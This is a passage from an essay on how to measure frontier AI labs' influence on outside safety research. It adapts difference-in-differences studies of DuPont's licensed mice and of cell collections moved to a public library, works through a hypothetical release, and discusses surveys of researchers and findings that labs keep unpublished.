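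| Grants and fellowships | Researchers follow lab money or a lab mentor | Growth starts with a funding round, mostly among people who acknowledge lab support |
| Access to models | A new model makes experiments possible or cheap | Growth starts when the model comes out, and includes subjects the lab hasn't written about |
| A problem everyone sees | News or everyday use draws attention to a fault | Outside papers increase before the release, or so soon after it that the work must have begun earlier |

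A famous lab's name can steer researchers toward a question as well as persuade them to cite a paper. An experiment could isolate the name's effect by showing researchers the same abstract, telling half of them that it came from Anthropic and half that it came from a small university, and asking what they would like to work on next. Publication data can't do this, which is why the study of safety benchmarks could not separate the benchmark authors' prominence from the quality of their work.

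Grants can steer people too, and a lab that stopped publishing could go on making them.

Access also depends on more than the labs. According to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, Canadian academics' demand for the chips that train AI models has risen 25-fold since 2013, and the national computing platform could recently meet only 20% of it. If a government bought more chips in the same year a lab released a tool, research on subjects that need a lot of computing power might grow because of either.

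### Mice that became easier to obtain

Economists who study science have had to separate similar causes, and some of their best evidence comes from events that made certain research materials easier to get while access to similar materials stayed the same.

One such event involved laboratory mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of genetically engineering them. Onco methods insert genes that make a mouse prone to cancer or other diseases, and Cre-lox turns off genes in particular tissues. Academics who wanted a licence had to report their progress to DuPont every year, limit informal exchanges of mice and give the company a claim on revenue from any commercial product.

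DuPont dropped these terms for academics in agreements with the US National Institutes of Health, which covered Cre-lox mice from July 1998 and Onco mice from July 1999. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) explains that researchers then needed only a one-page form and a small fee to cover the cost of the mouse. Nothing changed for knock-out mice, which lack a chosen gene, because the University of Utah had never enforced its patent on them.

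Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used this difference to estimate how research on DuPont's mice would have developed without the agreements. They matched 2,171 mice to the articles that first described them. The agreements affected 130 of the mice, and most of the rest were knock-out mice. Biologists who use a mouse normally cite the article that introduced it, so citations to that article are a fair record of who used the mouse and for what.

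The method is called difference-in-differences. It takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a similar group that the event didn't affect. In simplified form, the team's model was

log(expected citations in a year) = article effect + year effect + age effect + *ψ* × after

Here *after* is 1 for an article on a DuPont mouse once its agreement has had time to influence publications, and 0 otherwise. The team treated the year of each agreement and the following year as a transition. The article effect allows for lasting differences between mice, since some are more useful than others. The year and age effects allow for general growth in citations and for the rise and fall of interest in a paper. The estimate of *ψ* was 0.264, which means that citations rose by 30% relative to the comparison group (*e*^0.264 ≈ 1.30). The increase was 22% in the first three years after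 the transition and 43% later.

The team also asked whether the extra citations came from new people and new lines of research. They counted an author, institution, keyword or journal as new if it had not appeared in any earlier citation to that mouse's article.

| Citations counted by | Already linked to the mouse | New to the mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last author, usually the senior scientist | +13% | +38% |
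| Institution | +13% | +27% |
| Subject keyword | −8% | +26% |
| Journal | +20% | +38% |

The changes for familiar authors and keywords were not statistically significant. The keywords are useful evidence because an indexing service assigns them, so authors could not make old work appear to cover new subjects by using fashionable terms. A similar measure for safety research would help show whether outsiders had adopted Anthropic's questions or only its vocabulary.

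Murray and colleagues explain the newcomers with a simple model. Suppose the scientist on a line of research wants to pursue its most promising next step with probability *α*. If she doesn't, openness gives someone from another line a probability *φ* of learning about that step and taking it up. Then

chance that someone pursues the step = *α* + (1 − *α*) × *φ*

If *α* is 0.6 and *φ* rises from 0 to 0.25, the chance rises from 0.6 to 0.7. The increase comes from people who switch to the line from other work, which is close to the definition of steering.

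Different restrictions also held back different kinds of research. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and opening access to them raised citations in basic-research journals by 120% but left those in applied journals unchanged. Scientists could already get Onco mice but faced legal risk if they used them for applied work. Removing that restriction raised citations in applied journals by 57%, with no significant change in basic-research journals. The Cre-lox result rests on only 28 mice. Still, the contrast suggests that giving outsiders an AI lab's model could have different effects from relaxing its terms of use.

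The design has weaknesses. Academics had pressed for these agreements for years, so the agreements were not a complete surprise, although the team argues that nobody could have predicted their timing. The team found no significant difference in trend before the agreements, but the yearly estimates were imprecise because so few mice were affected. A scientist who is new to a mouse may also have been studying the same disease with a different one. The figures above come from the 2009 draft. In the abstract of the journal article, Murray and colleagues (2016) still report more new researchers and more diverse research, and add that openness did not reduce the creation of new mice.

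### Cells that moved to a public collection

Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied cells and other biological materials that moved into the American Type Culture Collection, a large nonprofit library that checks, stores and distributes them. Three specialised collections moved there for reasons unrelated to how much scientists used them. Two moved because the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering were short of money, and the third because a scientist at the National Cancer Institute changed jobs. The materials had been available before, but from smaller collections with less capacity to check and distribute them.

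The two economists paired each of the 108 articles they found linked to these materials with a very similar article from the same journal and year. They then separated the effect of the move from the advantage that articles on the moved materials already had, which was about 112% more citations than their pairs. The move itself added more than 70%. Together, the two effects give these articles about 3.6 times as many citations as their pairs (2.12 × 1.7), and someone who compared only the totals after the move would credit the public collection with the whole gap.

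Furman and Stern estimated a gain of 125% when they compared each article with its own past, and 68% when they allowed the two groups to have different trends. Their estimates ranged from 57% to 135% across all versions, so they established the direction of the effect more firmly than its size. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%.

They also checked whether scientists had merely changed which paper they cited. If so, other articles by the same authors on related work should have lost citations, but they gained them. Citations from papers that crossed several fields rose by more than 150%, while those from single-field papers fell slightly. A change in citing habits alone is unlikely to produce that pattern.

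Citations to the materials showed no clear upward trend relative to the comparison articles in the nine years before the move, though they rose a little two and three years before it. The gain was about 40% soon after the move and more than 125% ten years later. Measuring a lab's influence only a few months after a release could therefore miss much of it.

The gain was largest for articles that were moderately cited before the move. If lab releases follow the same pattern, studying only the most famous ones would underestimate the effect of easier access on the rest.

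These studies are stronger evidence than citation totals because they compare a paper with itself over time, and then with similar papers that the event didn't affect. They also separate the work's merits from the effect of making it easier to use. Stern told MIT News that producing knowledge doesn't mean others can use it (final version of the study: Furman and Stern 2011, *American Economic Review*). Neither study observed what scientists had planned to do, so both infer changes of direction from publications.

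### Applying the designs to lab releases

Researchers could adapt these designs to safety work but could not copy them exactly. Scientists could cite the articles on DuPont's mice for years before the mice became easy to get. AI labs usually publish a tool and its paper together, so there are no earlier citations to compare with those after the release.

A closer match would be a tool that outsiders knew about but couldn't use until later. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model until November over fears of misuse. Nine months is short, however, given that Murray and colleagues allowed up to two years for the agreements they studied to affect publications, and OpenAI released smaller versions in the meantime. A better case might be a lab that described a model organism and published its weights two years later.

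When a tool and its paper come out together, researchers could count outside papers on the subject instead of citations to the release. Labs publish on different subjects at different times, so a subject with a release in 2026 could serve as a comparison for one with a release in 2024, but only until the 2026 release. After that, the comparison would no longer be fair, because the effect of the 2026 release might still be growing, as happened with the biological materials.

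Subjects that have had no major lab release could serve as comparisons if they match the subject that had one in size, earlier growth and need for computing power. Very similar subjects may not be the best comparisons, because researchers are most likely to leave them for the lab's subject, or because they may benefit from the same tool.

The timing is harder to deal with because a lab chooses what to release and when, perhaps in response to outsiders' growing interest, whereas the biological collections moved because of budgets and job changes. Researchers should therefore look for changes in access that don't depend on interest in a safety subject. For instance, when a company retires an old model to save money, outsiders lose access to it, and a fall in work that relied on it would be informative.

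Awarding model access by lottery would be an even better test. Anthropic and OpenAI already give some researchers free use of their models. If more people applied than a lab could support, it could choose recipients at random and let someone outside the company compare what the winners and losers studied over the next two years. Random selection would make the two groups similar in talent, reputation and earlier interests. The lottery would measure the effect of access, not of the lab's published ideas, but it would need no comparison topic.

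### A worked example

Suppose a lab releases Concede, a hypothetical dataset on whether models admit their mistakes. Outside papers on that subject rise from 40 in the year before the release to 100 in the year after. For comparison, researchers choose papers on models that refuse harmless requests, a topic that had no release.

| Subject | Papers in the year before | Papers in the year after | Change |
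| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Admitting mistakes | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| Needless refusals | 40 | 80 | +40 |

estimated effect = (100 − 40) − (80 − 40) = 20

The comparison suggests that the release led to 20 of the 60 extra papers, and that the other 40 would have appeared anyway because the whole field was growing. Simply counting papers would attribute all 60 to the lab.

This estimate assumes that without Concede the two subjects would have grown by the same number of papers. Suppose that two years before the release there were 20 papers on admitting mistakes and 40 on needless refusals. Over the next year, before the lab had published anything, work on admitting mistakes grew by 20 papers and work on refusals did not grow. In the year after the release, work on admitting mistakes again grew by 20 more papers than work on refusals, so the estimated effect is what one would expect if Concede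 had changed nothing.

Researchers should check several earlier years and report the results. Even if two subjects developed similarly in those years, they could still diverge for reasons other than the dataset, such as news coverage or a grant programme that favours one of them just as the dataset comes out.

The estimate can also be too high if the release draws people from one subject to the other. Suppose that without the release there would have been 90 papers on each, and that Concede moved ten of them from refusals to mistakes. The counts would again be 100 and 80 and the estimate 20, although the release added only ten papers to its subject. Those ten are the most interesting papers for a study of steering, but the method counts them twice, as a gain for mistakes and a loss for refusals.

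The estimate could also be due to chance. If papers appear independently of one another, its standard error is the square root of 40 + 100 + 40 + 80, or about 16, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to 52. That interval includes zero, so a single release with these numbers would not be enough to show an effect. A study of the labs would have to pool many releases, as Murray and colleagues pooled 130 mice, but there may not be enough research topics with dozens of outside papers a year.

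Results can also depend on whether researchers measure growth in papers or in percentages. If one subject grows from 80 papers to 160 and another from 40 to 80, the first gains 40 more papers than the second, but both double. Percentages are probably the better choice in a field growing as fast as safety. Both economics studies used models that estimate proportional changes.

### Asking researchers

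Interviews and surveys could find cases of influence that publications miss. A researcher who abandoned a project might name the lab whose paper put him off, and a student could say which paper changed her thesis. Respondents can also describe how the influence reached them, such as through a conversation with a mentor or a blog post they never cited.

No published survey seems to have asked safety researchers how they choose their problems. *Studying People to Study AI* surveyed experts for a study of barriers to research with human participants. Its questionnaire records each expert's main area (technical, normative, sociotechnical or governance), how much they work with people in each area, and how long they have done AI research. A survey on choice of problem could reuse these background questions and add others about past employers, funders and abandoned projects.

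*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which technical problems, if solved, would most reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Respondents chose the areas that matched their expertise, and the results were meant to guide funders. But people don't always work on what they consider most important. If specialists rated one subject highly but mostly published on another, tools, money or a lab's example might explain the difference.

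The Brookings analysis describes conditions that might lead academics to give up a line of work, such as a lack of chips and the loss of colleagues to industry. It also argues that companies are increasingly able to set the field's direction. Its evidence is figures on staff, computing power and results, with no accounts from people who changed course, so it doesn't show that anyone left a subject.

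These accounts would need careful interpretation. Researchers may prefer to say they chose a problem because it was important, not because a lab made it fashionable. Someone whose project was going badly may blame competition from a company. People forget what they had planned, and those who left the field probably won't receive the survey. A question such as "Have the frontier labs influenced your choice of research?" is also leading.

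Records from before a release would help correct for this. Thesis proposals, grant applications and fellowship applications describe what people intended to study on a known date. With permission, researchers could compare those plans with the papers that followed. They could also interview people whose plans had changed, starting with a question that doesn't mention labs. A yearly survey of planned projects would provide similar records for people who don't apply for grants. Plans often change for reasons unrelated to releases, so researchers would still need a comparison with people whose subjects had no release.

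### Findings that labs keep private

Every design above needs something public, such as a dated release, a paper to cite or an artifact to download. Findings that a lab keeps to itself provide none of these, and labs appear to be publishing less.

Suppose a lab discovers that a popular way of monitoring models fails on its newest system and doesn't tell anyone. Outsiders keep writing 50 papers a year about the method, though perhaps 30 of those would have been about something else if the lab had published. The lab's silence has affected what outsiders study, but the publication record looks the same as if the lab had never run the experiment. Better data on citations, authors or subjects wouldn't help, because nobody outside knows which subject to examine or when the lab made the discovery.

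The mouse study could measure the effect of restrictions because the restricted mice were publicly known. Each had a published article, and it was clear which patents DuPont controlled. Outsiders have no list of private findings.

Word of a finding can also spread before the lab publishes it, which can distort estimates of the release's effect. Employees talk to friends, mentor fellows and change jobs. If word of a result gets out in January and the lab publishes it in September, the number of outside papers on the subject may start to rise before the release. A researcher would conclude from the early growth that outsiders had reached the subject on their own, when the lab had influenced them.

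Delayed disclosures offer some evidence of what outsiders miss while a result is private. A lab may publish an old result, or a former employee may describe one, and the account may give the date of the original experiment. Researchers could then test whether outside work changed after the disclosure. But labs would mostly disclose the results they were most willing to share, so these cases would reveal little about results they consider too sensitive or valuable to release. To learn about those, someone with access to a lab's internal records would have to compare the dates of its findings with outside publications from the same period.
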